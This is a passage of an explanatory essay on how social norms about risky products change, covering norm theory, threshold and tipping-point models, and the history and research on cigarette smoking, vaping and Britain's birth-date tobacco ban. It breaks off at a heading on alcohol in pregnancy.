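# How social norms about risky products and technologies change: tobacco, alcohol, phones and AI

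## What a social norm is and how institutions change it

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to. Norms determine much of what a society considers acceptable to smoke, drink, drive, watch or give to a child. They operate alongside the law, but sometimes they change long before it does, and sometimes they lead people to break it openly. They can change within a generation, and cigarettes are the standard example. According to New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre, smoking was once a pastime of upper-class men who could afford tobacco, became an ordinary habit in many countries during the first half of the twentieth century, and has declined since the 1960s.

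Doctors, campaigners, schools and governments have tried to bring about similar changes in drinking during pregnancy, driving after drinking, what children read and play, and phone use at school. Researchers use the term denormalisation for an institution's deliberate attempt to make a common practice seem abnormal or unacceptable. Parents and teachers now have to work out what to expect of one another about AI, such as whether a pupil may write an essay with a chatbot, or whether a ten-year-old should have one as a friend.

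### Two beliefs

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms in terms of people's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains that, on her definition, someone follows a social norm when she holds two beliefs. The first is that enough people in the relevant group behave a certain way in a given kind of situation. The second is that enough of them expect her to do the same, and may punish her if she doesn't. How many people count as "enough" varies from person to person.

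A smoker visiting friends might go out to the garden to smoke because she believes that guests generally do and that her hosts expect it. If she arrives to find six people smoking in the kitchen, she will drop the first belief. If the host offers her an ashtray, she will drop the second. In either case she may well smoke indoors, even though only her beliefs about other people have changed.

That dependence on other people distinguishes a social norm from a habit or a law. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is nearly universal, but it is a habit because hardly anyone would stop on learning that their neighbours had. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, points out that the state writes a law down, names the people it covers and fixes the penalty, while a social norm often goes unspoken, has no clear starting date, and relies on gossip, ridicule, praise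 and reputation.

Bicchieri tests whether a view is a private moral one by asking whether "everyone else does it" works as an excuse. It works fairly well for someone who skips dues that nobody pays, but not at all for a soldier who murders prisoners. A driver who would refuse to drive drunk even in a town where everybody did so holds a moral view, while one who refuses because friends would be appalled is following a norm. Their behavior looks the same, but the difference matters to anyone planning a campaign, because information about what other people do or think should influence the second driver and not the first.

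Bicchieri also distinguishes norms from conventions, such as putting the fork on the left. Once a convention is established, everyone has an interest in following it. Norms tend to exist where people are tempted to cheat. Suppose two flatmates share a bathroom. Each would most like the other to do all the cleaning and would least like to clean alone, but would rather they both clean than neither. Each is better off not cleaning, whatever the other does, so the bathroom stays dirty. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

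A norm of pulling one's weight changes the ranking. Skipping while the other cleans drops from first place to third, because it brings reproach or guilt, and cleaning together rises to first. Neither of them cleaning now ranks second, and cleaning alone is still the worst. The new game has two stable outcomes, one where both clean and one where neither does. Bicchieri argues that every norm creates this kind of game, including cruel norms that leave the whole group worse off. So a norm can persist after any good reason for it is gone, and can then collapse quickly once people expect it to.

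Psychologists call roughly the same two beliefs descriptive and injunctive norms. A descriptive norm is what people believe others do, and an injunctive norm is what people believe others approve or disapprove of. *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* (East, Hitchman and colleagues, 2019) uses the terms this way. The two can conflict, as when a fifteen-year-old thinks that most of the class vapes and that most adults disapprove of it.

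The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that people also weigh an act's social meaning, which is what others take the act to say about the person who does it. If a taxi passenger fastens the seat belt where hardly anyone wears one, the driver may take it as an insult to their driving. Where everybody buckles up, or the law requires it, the driver sees no insult. A legislature can therefore reduce the risk of offence without fining anyone, because the law gives the passenger a reason to wear the belt that has nothing to do with the driver. Some philosophers trace such meanings back to norms themselves. In the account of Brennan and colleagues, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, people hold one another to account for a practice, and the practice then comes to stand for shared values and even a shared identity.

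### When a group is wrong about itself

A norm rests on people's beliefs about each other, and those beliefs can be mistaken. Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most people privately reject a practice but wrongly think most others accept it.

The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that college students misjudged their peers' attitudes to alcohol. In four studies, they compared students' own attitudes with their estimates of what their peers thought. Students believed that they were less comfortable with campus drinking than the average student was. This can't be true of students on average, so some of them must have been wrong. The gap appeared even when students compared themselves with their own friends. One of the studies followed students through a semester and found that the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly imagined, which brought that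 norm closer to being true, while the women's did not. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, say that a majority of students share this misperception. The measured gap may be larger than the real one, because students who want to look sensible to a researcher will understate their own ease with drinking.

*A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) reviews explanations for how a whole campus can misjudge its own opinion. In a large group nobody can observe everyone, so people judge from the members they notice, who are often unusual. Studies of prisons found that guards and inmates each believed their own side was more hostile to the other than it was, partly because hardliners appointed themselves spokesmen. Something similar plausibly happens with drinking, since a loud party is easier to notice than students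 who stay in.

When people misjudge what others think, a practice can continue after they have stopped supporting it. Around 1930 Daniel Katz surveyed American college students and found that most White fraternity members had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities. Most of them voted to exclude minorities anyway, because they thought they were alone in their view. Miller concludes that a change in private attitudes is not enough to change a norm, because the group also has to learn that attitudes have changed.

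Scholars disagree about whether a social norm needs private support. On Bicchieri's account, a norm can exist even if almost nobody privately supports it, provided people think others do. Brennan and colleagues require that a significant share of the group holds the attitude and that a significant share knows this, so a practice that rests wholly on mistaken beliefs about others' views is hard to count as a norm. Bicchieri's definition suits risky products better because it covers the case reformers hope to find, in which everyone conforms and nobody approves. But a campaign's belief that most people secretly agree with it deserves suspicion, since the belief is flattering and people sometimes keep doing something because they like it.

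### Thresholds, with numbers

Beliefs about others explain why each person acts as they do, but not what a crowd of such people will do together. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, explained the crowd's behavior using each person's threshold, which is the share of others who must act before that person will act too. For example, someone at a dull lecture may wait for a few more people to leave before leaving.

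Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square who might riot. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 riots unprompted and breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody else has a threshold low enough to join. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, while the number of rioters falls from 100 to one.

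The general rule is short. Let *r(t)* be the share of the group that has acted by time *t*, and let *F(x)* be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*

and the process stops where *F(r) = r*. In the first crowd, one rioter makes two people willing, two make three willing, and so on. In the second, the number of people with a threshold of 1 or lower is one, which is the number already rioting, so nothing more happens.

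Granovetter warns against inferring a group's wishes from its behaviour. A newspaper would call the first crowd a mob of radicals and the second a group of solid citizens with one lunatic among them, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes an even starker case, in which each of a hundred people would act if one other person did, so nobody ever acts. Parents who sign joint pledges to delay smartphones are trying to get out of roughly this position.

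The model takes people's preferences as given, and in its simplest form everyone can see everyone else. It is also fragile, in that a change in one person's threshold can change the whole outcome, but this is partly an artefact of making thresholds perfectly sharp. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the sharp threshold with a probability of joining that rises smoothly as the number of participants approaches a person's threshold, and they let people drop out again. At one of their settings, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has about a 45 per cent chance of joining in the next round, compared with zero in Granovetter's version. With this small amount of randomness, most of the fragility disappeared, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. A national norm is therefore unlikely to depend on one individual, though the norm in a group as small as a friendship group or school class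 might.

### How large a minority does it take?

How many people must act regardless of what others do before the rest follow? Earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 per cent of a population. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this directly with 194 people, recruited online and placed in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both the same picture of a face, which each then named. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

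In five groups, the confederates made up less than a quarter of the total, and an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants had switched by the end. In the other five, they made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and adoption of the new name reached 72 to 100 per cent. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues say that the one-quarter tipping point is not universal. Their participants had strong reasons to match a partner, no reason to be attached to the old name and no addiction to overcome. The researchers found that the minority needed to be only slightly larger when people were biased towards the established choice, but they found this in simulations, not with real participants. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) also specifies a fully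 connected network, in which everyone in a group could meet everyone else, whereas real acquaintances come in clusters.

Later modelling has made the size of the minority needed to change a convention look even less fixed. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, found that when people interact in groups as well as in pairs, a very small minority can sometimes be enough, depending in a complicated way on group size. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) puts the typical range at 20 to 30 per cent, but notes that it shifts with network structure and how people think.

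A deeper limit is that a name for a face is a convention in Bicchieri's sense, because no participant thought the others *ought* to use it. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) came closer to studying a norm. In the experiment, 1,020 students in 54 groups, mostly of 20, chose between blue and green over many rounds with changing partners. At first everyone earned more from blue. Preferences then switched one person at a time until everyone would have earned more from green. Anyone whose choice differed from their partner's paid a penalty, which was largest for those who moved first.

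Their model gives the share of people who must defect before the rest have reason to follow:

*tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (b / p)*

Here *b* is the gain from choosing the colour one now prefers and *p* is the maximum penalty for choosing a different colour from the others. When the gain was 14 per cent of the penalty, the threshold was 43 per cent and none of six groups abandoned blue, even though by the end every member would have been better off with green. When the gain was 40 per cent of the penalty, the threshold fell to 30 per cent and all six groups switched. When participants could set the penalties themselves, they set them too high, and five groups out of six stayed with blue.

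These students also knew how and when preferences were shifting, so pluralistic ignorance can't explain the failures. They knew that others wanted to change but didn't expect them to do it. With the threshold held at 43 per cent, a poll in which people stated their preferred colour led five of six groups to switch. Telling them what other groups had come to prefer worked in four of six. Faster feedback about what everyone was doing worked in only one, apparently because it showed people who might have switched first how few others were switching. The ranking of these remedies is more interesting than the exact figures, which won't carry over to cigarettes or phones because the participants were students choosing colours for money, and no company was spending money to keep them on blue.

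### What institutions can do

Institutions have to change norms indirectly, because nobody can repeal a norm the way a parliament repeals a law. They have to influence what people see others doing, what they think others approve of, and the consequences of being different. They have eight main ways to do this.

- Information: a health ministry publishes evidence of harm, which changes private opinions first and the norm only when people notice that others have changed theirs.
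- Price: a tax makes the product dearer, so fewer people use it and everyone else sees less of it.
- Place restrictions: a ban in restaurants or on trains takes the practice out of sight and spares bystanders from having to object in person.
- Age limits: a legal minimum age gives parents and shopkeepers a common line to point to, even where enforcement is weak.
- School rules: a head teacher can change what a whole year group does on the same morning, so that no pupil has to go first.
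- Professional advice: doctors, midwives and teachers give people a standard they can cite without sounding prudish or rude.
- Litigation: a lawsuit can bring company documents into the open and shift blame from the user to the manufacturer.
- Stories in the media: journalists and scriptwriters show millions of people an act they rarely witness, along with how other characters react to it.

Companies can use several of these levers too, and tobacco firms did so before governments did. The Public Health Communication Centre attributes the rise of smoking to cheap mass production, intensive marketing and social settings that made smoking look welcome, including the ashtrays that tobacco firms supplied. When governments later tried to reduce smoking, the firms recast it as a matter of personal choice, which is an argument about its social meaning.

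### Measuring a norm

Researchers mostly measure norms by asking people. A good survey has separate questions about what respondents do or think themselves, what they believe others do, and what they believe others think. Reed College's *What is Pluralistic Ignorance?* explains that researchers can detect pluralistic ignorance by checking whether the average of people's own attitudes differs significantly from the average of their guesses about the group. The sample must represent the group, or the first average may not reflect the group's actual norm.

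In the study by East and colleagues, interviewers asked smokers how many of their five closest friends smoked, which is a descriptive norm. They also asked whether smokers agreed that people important to them thought they should not smoke and that society disapproved of smoking, which are injunctive norms. A separate item asked for the smoker's own opinion. None of these items tests the conditional part of Bicchieri's definition. A person can do something, believe that others do it and believe that they approve, and still be acting from habit. To test whether the behaviour depends on the belief, a researcher has to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes too, as was possible in the experiments with colours and faces.

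Norms and behaviour can also change separately. Price or illness can make people give something up without changing their view of what others approve of. A strong norm can lead people to continue a practice in private rather than stop. Among the Ik, a people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied during a famine, hungry hunters went out alone so that nobody would be there to expect a share of the meat. The trouble they took to avoid sharing showed that the norm still existed, though an observer counting acts of sharing would have concluded that it had disappeared.

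Even the survey answers can change for reasons unrelated to what the public thinks. Between 2002 and 2015, the share of daily smokers in four countries who said society disapproved of smoking fell from 83 to 78 per cent, while smoking declined in all four. East and colleagues tentatively suggest that smokers met fewer people who minded their smoking once smoke-free laws had sent them outside.

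## Cigarette smoking: from ordinary habit to rare practice

In 1965, 42.4 per cent of American adults smoked. The figure was 9.9 per cent in 2024 and, according to Fortune (2026), 9 per cent in 2025. The government surveys behind these figures count people as smokers if they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives and now smoke every day or some days. The American Lung Association gives 23.3 per cent for 2000, so smoking fell by an average of a little over half a percentage point a year both before and after 2000, although it hardly moved for much of the 1990s. A law or lawsuit that came long after the decline began does not by itself explain the whole decline.

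### Two decades of warnings

In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in London, published studies comparing lung cancer patients with other patients. Doll and Hill's study covered 709 patients with lung cancer and 709 without it. Only two of the 649 men with cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it, which gives some idea of how ordinary the habit was. The case against cigarettes rested on that small difference and on the larger number of heavy smokers among the men with cancer.

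Tobacco companies responded by attacking the researchers and selling filter cigarettes, which, as the Public Health Communication Centre notes, falsely implied that the danger had shrunk. In January 1964 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesman on public health, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The historian Sarah Milov told Marketplace, an American radio programme, that the committee's report wasn't the turning point people often remember it as. Smoking dipped slightly after the report, but the decline had been reversed by the following year.

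By 1969 about seven in ten Americans told the pollster Gallup that smoking caused lung cancer, yet more than a third of adults still smoked, so disbelief can't explain much of why people kept smoking. Many smokers were addicted. Even after the warning, they also still saw other people smoke in offices, in restaurants and on aeroplanes, and put out ashtrays for guests.

In 1967 a lawyer, John Banzhaf, persuaded the Federal Communications Commission that the fairness doctrine, which obliged broadcasters to air both sides of a controversy, covered cigarette commercials. Stations then had to air roughly one free anti-smoking message for every three cigarette commercials. Annual consumption fell from about 4,280 cigarettes per adult in 1967 to just under 4,000 in 1970. Congress banned cigarette commercials on television and radio from January 1971. With no commercials left to balance, stations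 dropped most of the free messages, and consumption rose for the next few years. National totals over so short a period can't prove that the messages worked, but they suggest that answering advertisements can sometimes reduce smoking more than banning them.

### Smoke as a wrong to bystanders

In 1970 Clara Gouin, a stay-at-home mother in Maryland, and a few friends took the ashtrays out of their houses. According to Milov, they knew they were breaking a social norm and that guests might think them bad hostesses, so they had to encourage one another. They founded the Group Against Smoking Pollution (GASP), and within a year it had sent out more than 500 kits for starting new chapters.

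Donna Shimp, a customer service representative at New Jersey Bell Telephone, was so allergic to smoke that she wore a gas mask at work. She sued the company in 1976 and won, which set a precedent for rules on workplace smoking. She later advised other businesses, arguing mainly from cost rather than rights. She told them that smokers took more breaks, damaged equipment, fell ill more often and cost more to insure. Milov says this argument appealed to American companies in the 1980s, when they were worried about foreign competition.

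The movement against secondhand smoke began before the science was firm. *Science, politics, and ideology in the campaign against environmental tobacco smoke* (Bayer and Colgrove, 2002) describes the evidence that activists used in the 1970s as suggestive and incomplete. Better evidence began to appear in 1981, when the epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published results from a 14-year study of 91,540 non-smoking wives in Japan. Those whose husbands smoked 20 or more cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about twice the rate of those whose husbands didn't smoke. A small Greek study published that year also found a higher risk, while an American Cancer Society study found little or no increase.

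In 1986 the Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, said that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers. Later reviews estimated that living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of the disease by 20 to 30 per cent. A smoker's risk is roughly 15 to 30 times a non-smoker's. The danger to bystanders is therefore far smaller than the danger to smokers, but it changed public opinion in a way that the larger danger had not.

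Third-party harm, meaning harm to someone other than the user, changes who is entitled to complain. While people believed that smoking endangered only smokers, a smoker could tell a colleague who objected that the choice was not theirs to interfere in. Once people believed that the smoke was injuring the colleague, the smoker could no longer say this. Asking someone to put out a cigarette became reasonable rather than rude, and lighting up in company, which had been sociable, began to look inconsiderate.

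This also meant that many more people could enforce the new norm. More than half of American adults were already non-smokers in 1965, so the movement could have a majority behind it without persuading any smokers. It only needed non-smokers to think that they could object and that others would back them.

In 1978 the Roper Organization, a pollster for the tobacco industry, told the companies' lobby group, the Tobacco Institute, that concern about bystanders was the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced. SourceWatch's *Tobacco's Secondhand Science of Smoke-Filled Rooms*, a page on a wiki about corporate lobbying, describes how the companies' lawyers and public relations advisers set out to build a scientific case against the evidence on second-hand smoke.

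Bayer and Colgrove trace the emphasis on bystanders partly to American politics, in which it is hard to win support for laws that protect adults from themselves. Many people in public health also wanted fewer smokers, and they expected restrictions in public places to help. This made the campaign slightly disingenuous, since campaigners talked about protecting the waitress while also hoping to get the customer to quit. Research eventually supported what they said about the waitress, but those who demanded bans in 1975 were counting on evidence they didn't yet have.

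### Bans, taxes and the courts

Towns and counties acted first. Milov says that local governments restricted smoking in public places while Congress repeatedly failed to pass bills on non-smokers' rights, and that the industry found local restrictions harder to stop than federal bills.

California then went furthest. In November 1988 its voters approved Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes and set aside part of the money for anti-smoking education. The education programme tried to change views about where people should smoke, rather than working on smokers one at a time. In the late 1990s California became the first place in the world to ban smoking in bars, which were the hardest case because many customers wanted to smoke while they drank. Before the ban, UC San Diego recounts, the programme ran advertisements featuring testimony from bar workers and sent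 people to talk to bar owners and staff.

The American Lung Association's *State of Tobacco Control 2023* (2023) lists 28 smoke-free states, up from two some twenty years earlier. The average state tax on a pack rose from 62 cents in January 2003 to $1.91 in January 2022, roughly doubling after inflation. Taxes can reduce smoking even if norms don't change. Economists commonly estimate that a 10 per cent rise in price cuts adult consumption by about 4 per cent, with a larger effect on teenagers, who have less money. But legislatures can pass these taxes more easily where few voters smoke.

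Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954, but by the mid-1990s the companies had still not paid damages to any of them. The companies' best argument was that smokers had known the risk and taken it. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, avoided this argument by suing to recover what the state had spent on treating poor smokers. Taxpayers, like people exposed to second-hand smoke, had not chosen to take the risk, so the companies could no longer blame the plaintiff. Other states filed similar suits, and the litigation made millions of pages of company documents public.

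In November 1998 the largest cigarette companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. They agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising and to disband the Tobacco Institute. They also raised prices by 45 cents a pack that month, so for smokers the settlement worked like a large tax. The states spent only a small part of the money on preventing smoking.

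Smith (2025), in *Smoke-Free Youth, Stalled Adults*, reports that smoking among American high school students rose from 27.5 per cent in 1991 to 36.4 per cent in 1997, before its long fall. During those years, more offices and restaurants banned smoking, and adults were coming to accept that smoke harmed others. The stricter norm among adults evidently didn't carry over to their children, and it may have made cigarettes more appealing to some of them. The fall began around the time cigarette prices jumped and tobacco companies lost much of their outdoor advertising.

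### How much of the decline did norms cause?

Researchers have tried to measure social norms about smoking and compare them with smoking rates. Much of their data comes from 40 questions on tobacco that the National Cancer Institute prepared in 1992 for a large census survey. Gower, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Smoking Restrictions, Rules About Smoking in the Home*, used the responses to study smoking rules at work and at home and attitudes to smoking in public places.

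In *Social norms and the decline in US cigarette smoking*, David Strong and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million responses to the same survey from 1992 to 2022. According to UC San Diego, they built a scale of support for restricting smoking in places such as hospitals, restaurants, bars, playgrounds and casinos. Support grew steadily, particularly for restrictions in indoor public places. States with stronger support had lower smoking rates.

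Alamar and Glantz (2006), in *Effect of increased social unacceptability of cigarette smoking*, had earlier used similar questions to compare the effects of norms and price on cigarette consumption. They calculated an elasticity for each (the percentage change in consumption for a one per cent change in price or in their index of unacceptability). The two elasticities were about the same size, and each effect was independent of the other. They estimated that consumption would fall by 15 per cent if the average American came to think about smoking more as Californians did, the same effect as raising the tax on a pack by $1.17.

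The result is striking, but the index measures where respondents themselves think smoking should be allowed. A person can want smoke-free restaurants without knowing what their neighbours want.

A state's average opinion also depends on how many of its residents smoke, because non-smokers are more willing to restrict smoking than smokers are. If non-smokers in every state would ban smoking in eight places out of ten and smokers in four, the average would be 7.6 places in a state where 10 per cent of people smoke and 6.8 in a state where 30 per cent do. The state with fewer smokers would appear to have the stronger norm, although nobody's opinion had affected anybody's smoking. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing non-smokers only with non-smokers. But people who rarely meet smokers may find it easier to support a ban, so low smoking could lead to strict opinions as easily as the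 other way round.

Workplace bans allow a better test because each ban starts on a particular date and applies to only some people. The economists William Evans, Matthew Farrelly and Edward Montgomery compared American workers in the early 1990s. They estimated that a ban at work reduced the share of workers who smoked by five percentage points and cut daily consumption among those who still smoked by 10 per cent. Workers with healthier habits were more likely to have jobs at firms with bans, but the result held when the economists checked for this. The effect was also largest among people who worked the most hours per week, as one would expect if the bans caused it.

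A national ban can appear to have much less effect. Italy banned smoking in public places in 2005, and *Smoking Ban Policies in Italy* finds that tobacco consumption had been falling since 2001 and that the trend did not change when the law took effect. An earlier Italian study had found only a short-term effect. One explanation is that many of the people a ban would influence have already changed their habits by the time a parliament can pass it. Another is that national totals are too coarse to show an effect on people who spend their days in offices and bars. Even where a ban clearly reduces smoking, it may not have done so by changing the norm. A smoker who has to take a lift and stand in the rain for each cigarette may smoke less because of the inconvenience, not because of what other people think.

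A four-country survey of 23,831 daily smokers by East and colleagues found that perceived disapproval of smoking weakened between 2002 and 2015, while smoking declined. The researchers had expected it to strengthen. The finding goes against the simple account in which disapproval grows as smoking declines. The share who said that society disapproved rose to 87 per cent in 2006–07 and then fell. The share who said that people important to them thought they shouldn't smoke fell from 89 to 82 per cent over the whole period. The share with at least three smokers among their five closest friends stayed at about 55 per cent.

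Social norms could still have helped reduce smoking if the smokers who minded disapproval had quit, leaving a sample of people who minded or noticed it less. East and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that the remaining smokers were increasingly marginalised and may have developed a "siege mentality". But their later samples were better educated and smoked less heavily, which they point out doesn't fit well. They doubt that e-cigarettes were responsible, since those became popular only around 2010 and the shift began in 2006–07. Most participants also answered only one wave of the survey, so the trend mainly compares different people. The findings show that smoking can keep falling for years while the people who still smoke report less pressure to stop, but they don't show that norms are irrelevant to quitting.

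Studies of friends and families come closer to showing how a norm would operate. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler reconstructed the social ties of 12,067 Americans from 1971 to 2003 and found that people tended to quit in clusters. When someone's husband or wife quit, that person's chance of smoking fell by 67 per cent, and when a friend quit it fell by 36 per cent. Granovetter's thresholds would predict this clustering. But friends also resemble each other, share workplaces and pay the same cigarette taxes, and critics have argued that such data can't fully separate influence from resemblance.

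A country's norms can't be assigned at random, so correlations will probably never show how much norms contributed to the fall in smoking from 42 to 9 per cent. Norms may have reduced smoking, the fall in smoking may have strengthened norms against it, and prices, health warnings and lawsuits may have done both. Nobody has a convincing estimate of the effect of norms, direct or indirect. Some direct effect seems likely, because people do quit when those around them quit. The indirect effect may well be larger, because changing norms seem to have helped make it politically possible to pass the taxes and bans with the best evidence behind them, which would have had no chance in 1960.

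### The people who still smoke

Smoking hasn't become rare everywhere. It remains normal in many blue-collar workforces, according to *Tobacco*, the Berkeley Media Studies Group's history of tobacco control. In Britain, more than five million adults still smoke, and smoking is concentrated among disadvantaged people (Jackson, Cheeseman and Brown, 2026, *The UK's Tobacco and Vapes Act puts the end of smoking within reach*).

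The people around these smokers see smoking differently from the rest of the country. *Perceived non-smoking norms and motivation to stop smoking, quit attempts, and cessation* (Jackson, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,521 adults in England in March 2016. Between 60 and 77 per cent of all adults thought that others disapproved, or would disapprove, of their smoking, depending on whether the question was about a partner, family or friends. Among people who had smoked in the past year, 48 per cent thought their family disapproved and only 17 per cent thought their friends did. For many smokers, then, the disapproval comes from relatives, doctors and strangers rather than friends, and they can easily take it as contempt from people who are better off.

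Respondents to the same survey greatly overestimated how common smoking is. About 18 per cent of the sample smoked, and 40 per cent of adults had no smoker among the five people closest to them, yet two-thirds called smoking common or very common. Smokers and non-smokers were about equally likely to say so. A health ministry could try telling people the true figure, which would be cheap and would not shame anyone.

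Disapproval can also lead smokers to hide their habit. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers*, a randomised trial, started from the idea that large pictures of disease on a pack increase the stigma of carrying it, so smokers hide it. Observers in countries that require such pictures had noticed fewer packs on display. This is good news for campaigners, because teenagers who see fewer packs will think that fewer people smoke, but it also means that smokers are concealing an addiction. Shame may also distort smoking statistics, if some smokers tell interviewers that they don't smoke.

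Whether governments should stigmatise anyone on purpose is a moral question that smoking rates alone can't answer. In 2006 Ronald Bayer and Jennifer Stuber argued that doing so might be justified if it reduced disease among the most vulnerable. The legal scholar Scott Burris replied that stigma is a cruel form of social control and that the evidence for its benefits is thin. Jackson, Proudfoot and colleagues raise the practical concern that stressing how unacceptable smoking is may alienate poorer smokers, who have fewer resources to help them quit.

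Defenders of denormalisation have evidence that social pressure may help poorer smokers too. In *Anti-smoking social norms are associated with increased cessation behaviours*, Schoenaker, Brennan and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,348 smokers in the Australian state of Victoria and contacted them again a week later. They asked the smokers whether family and friends disapproved of their smoking, whether they were embarrassed to be smokers, and whether they lived with someone who had recently tried to quit. Smokers who reported stronger anti-smoking norms also reported more quitting behaviour, and this held for poorer smokers as well as better-off ones. If that is right, sparing poorer smokers the pressure would also deny its benefit to the group that smoking kills most often.

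A week is a short time, though, and an attempt to quit may not succeed. In the English survey, women who perceived more disapproval were more likely to have tried to quit in the past year, but men weren't. Defenders also say that the proper target is the industry and its product, and that a campaign can attack both without sneering at smokers. A well-made advertisement can do that, but it is harder to ensure that neighbours won't sneer. The least contentious answer is to fund help with quitting wherever a government puts more pressure on smokers, and Jackson, Cheeseman and Brown want that money to go first to the groups that smoke most.

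Researchers at UC San Diego project that the American smoking rate will drop below 5 per cent by 2035, but smoking is declining much more slowly among people over 50, so diseases caused by lifelong smoking will take longer to decline. *Twenty years on from smoke-free legislation in Scotland* concludes that Scotland will probably miss its target of getting below 5 per cent by 2034 unless it takes additional measures.

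### Vaping and the norm against smoking

E-cigarettes deliver nicotine without burning tobacco, and about 7 per cent of American adults used them in 2025. CIDRAP's *Tobacco use among US adults, 2023-2024* notes that vaping is much more common among young adults. Some people in public health feared that e-cigarettes would renormalise smoking, because teenagers who saw people vaping might conclude that cigarettes were acceptable too.

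American surveys so far give little support to the fear that vaping would make smoking normal again. Vu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Social Norms Toward Cigarette Smoking and E-cigarette Use*, analysed answers from 12- to 17-year-olds between 2015 and 2021. Current vaping rose from 4.1 to 8.8 per cent by 2018–19, while cigarette smoking fell and kept falling afterwards. The share of young people with at least a few friends who smoked dropped from 26.1 to 7.9 per cent over the whole period. These surveys can't rule out that smoking would have declined faster without vaping, but vaping didn't bring smoking back into fashion.

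Norms about vaping were less steady. The share with friends who vaped fell from 31.6 to 27.6 per cent, rose to 34.5 and then fell to 22.3. In 2015–16 only 55.4 per cent thought that most people disapproved of vaping, compared with 73.3 per cent for smoking. By 2020 these shares had risen to 77.5 per cent for vaping and 84.2 per cent for smoking, and both fell slightly in 2021. The pandemic makes the last two years hard to interpret, since teenagers saw less of their friends and more of their parents.

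In the same study, the odds that a teenager vaped in 2021, as opposed to never having used either product, were about 15 times as high for those with friends who vaped. The odds were about 70 per cent lower for those who thought that people important to them viewed vaping negatively. Believing that the general public disapproved was not associated with less vaping. Teenagers who vape may seek out friends who do too, so the 15-fold difference does not measure peer pressure. The public's disapproval seems to matter much less than that of parents and others close to the teenager, which is relevant to anyone planning a campaign.

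### Britain's tobacco-free generation

The United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 challenges the idea that smoking is something for adults. Its central rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, when shops anywhere in the country will commit an offence if they sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026). The oldest people in that group turn 18 that day, and the legal age will in effect rise by a year every year. Adults will also commit an offence if they buy tobacco for people in the group. The rule covers only sale and supply, so people in the group won't break it by smoking.

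The Maldives brought in a similar ban in November 2025. New Zealand passed one earlier, but a new government repealed it before it took effect. *New year, new smokefree future*, a press release from the British anti-smoking charity ASH, cites modelling in which smoking among 14- to 30-year-olds falls from 11.2 per cent in 2023 to effectively zero by 2050. Such projections depend heavily on how many shops obey the ban and how many young people get cigarettes from older friends.

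Matthes and Berrick (2026), in *Reshaping the social meaning of smoking*, argue that the law's effect on norms may matter as much as its effect on sales. An age limit of 18 marks cigarettes as something for adults, which makes them more appealing to a 15-year-old. Tobacco companies understood this, and research that one of them commissioned in 1975 described cigarettes as "the entrance ticket to the hall of the adult society". Companies have generally preferred fixed age limits, and during the British consultation they proposed raising the age to 21 instead of tying the ban to date of birth. Under a date-of-birth ban, there is no birthday on which smoking becomes acceptable. Matthes and Berrick also expect each new group of teenagers to have fewer older smokers to copy, as those smokers die or quit.

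Berrick has advocated the policy since at least 2013, so the essay is a work of advocacy. Its argument about age limits is good, and the companies' preference for such limits supports it. Its prediction about norms is untested. In 2040 a shop will be able to sell cigarettes to someone of 32 but not to someone of 31, and people may conclude that smoking is unacceptable at any age, or only that the law is odd. Banning a product also sometimes makes it more appealing. With adult smoking in England at 10.3 per cent, according to ASH, the norm among most teenagers has already changed, so the law will have to make its difference in the families and neighbourhoods where smoking is still common.

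For vapes, the Act keeps a fixed minimum age, the approach that Matthes and Berrick criticise for cigarettes. According to the current version of the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024), the birth-date rule doesn't apply to vapes, which shops may sell to anyone aged 18 or over. A 15-year-old in Britain can therefore still look forward to buying nicotine legally at 18. The government treats vapes differently because vaping is less harmful than smoking and helps some adults to quit.

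## Alcohol in pregnancy: strong disapproval, persistent drinking

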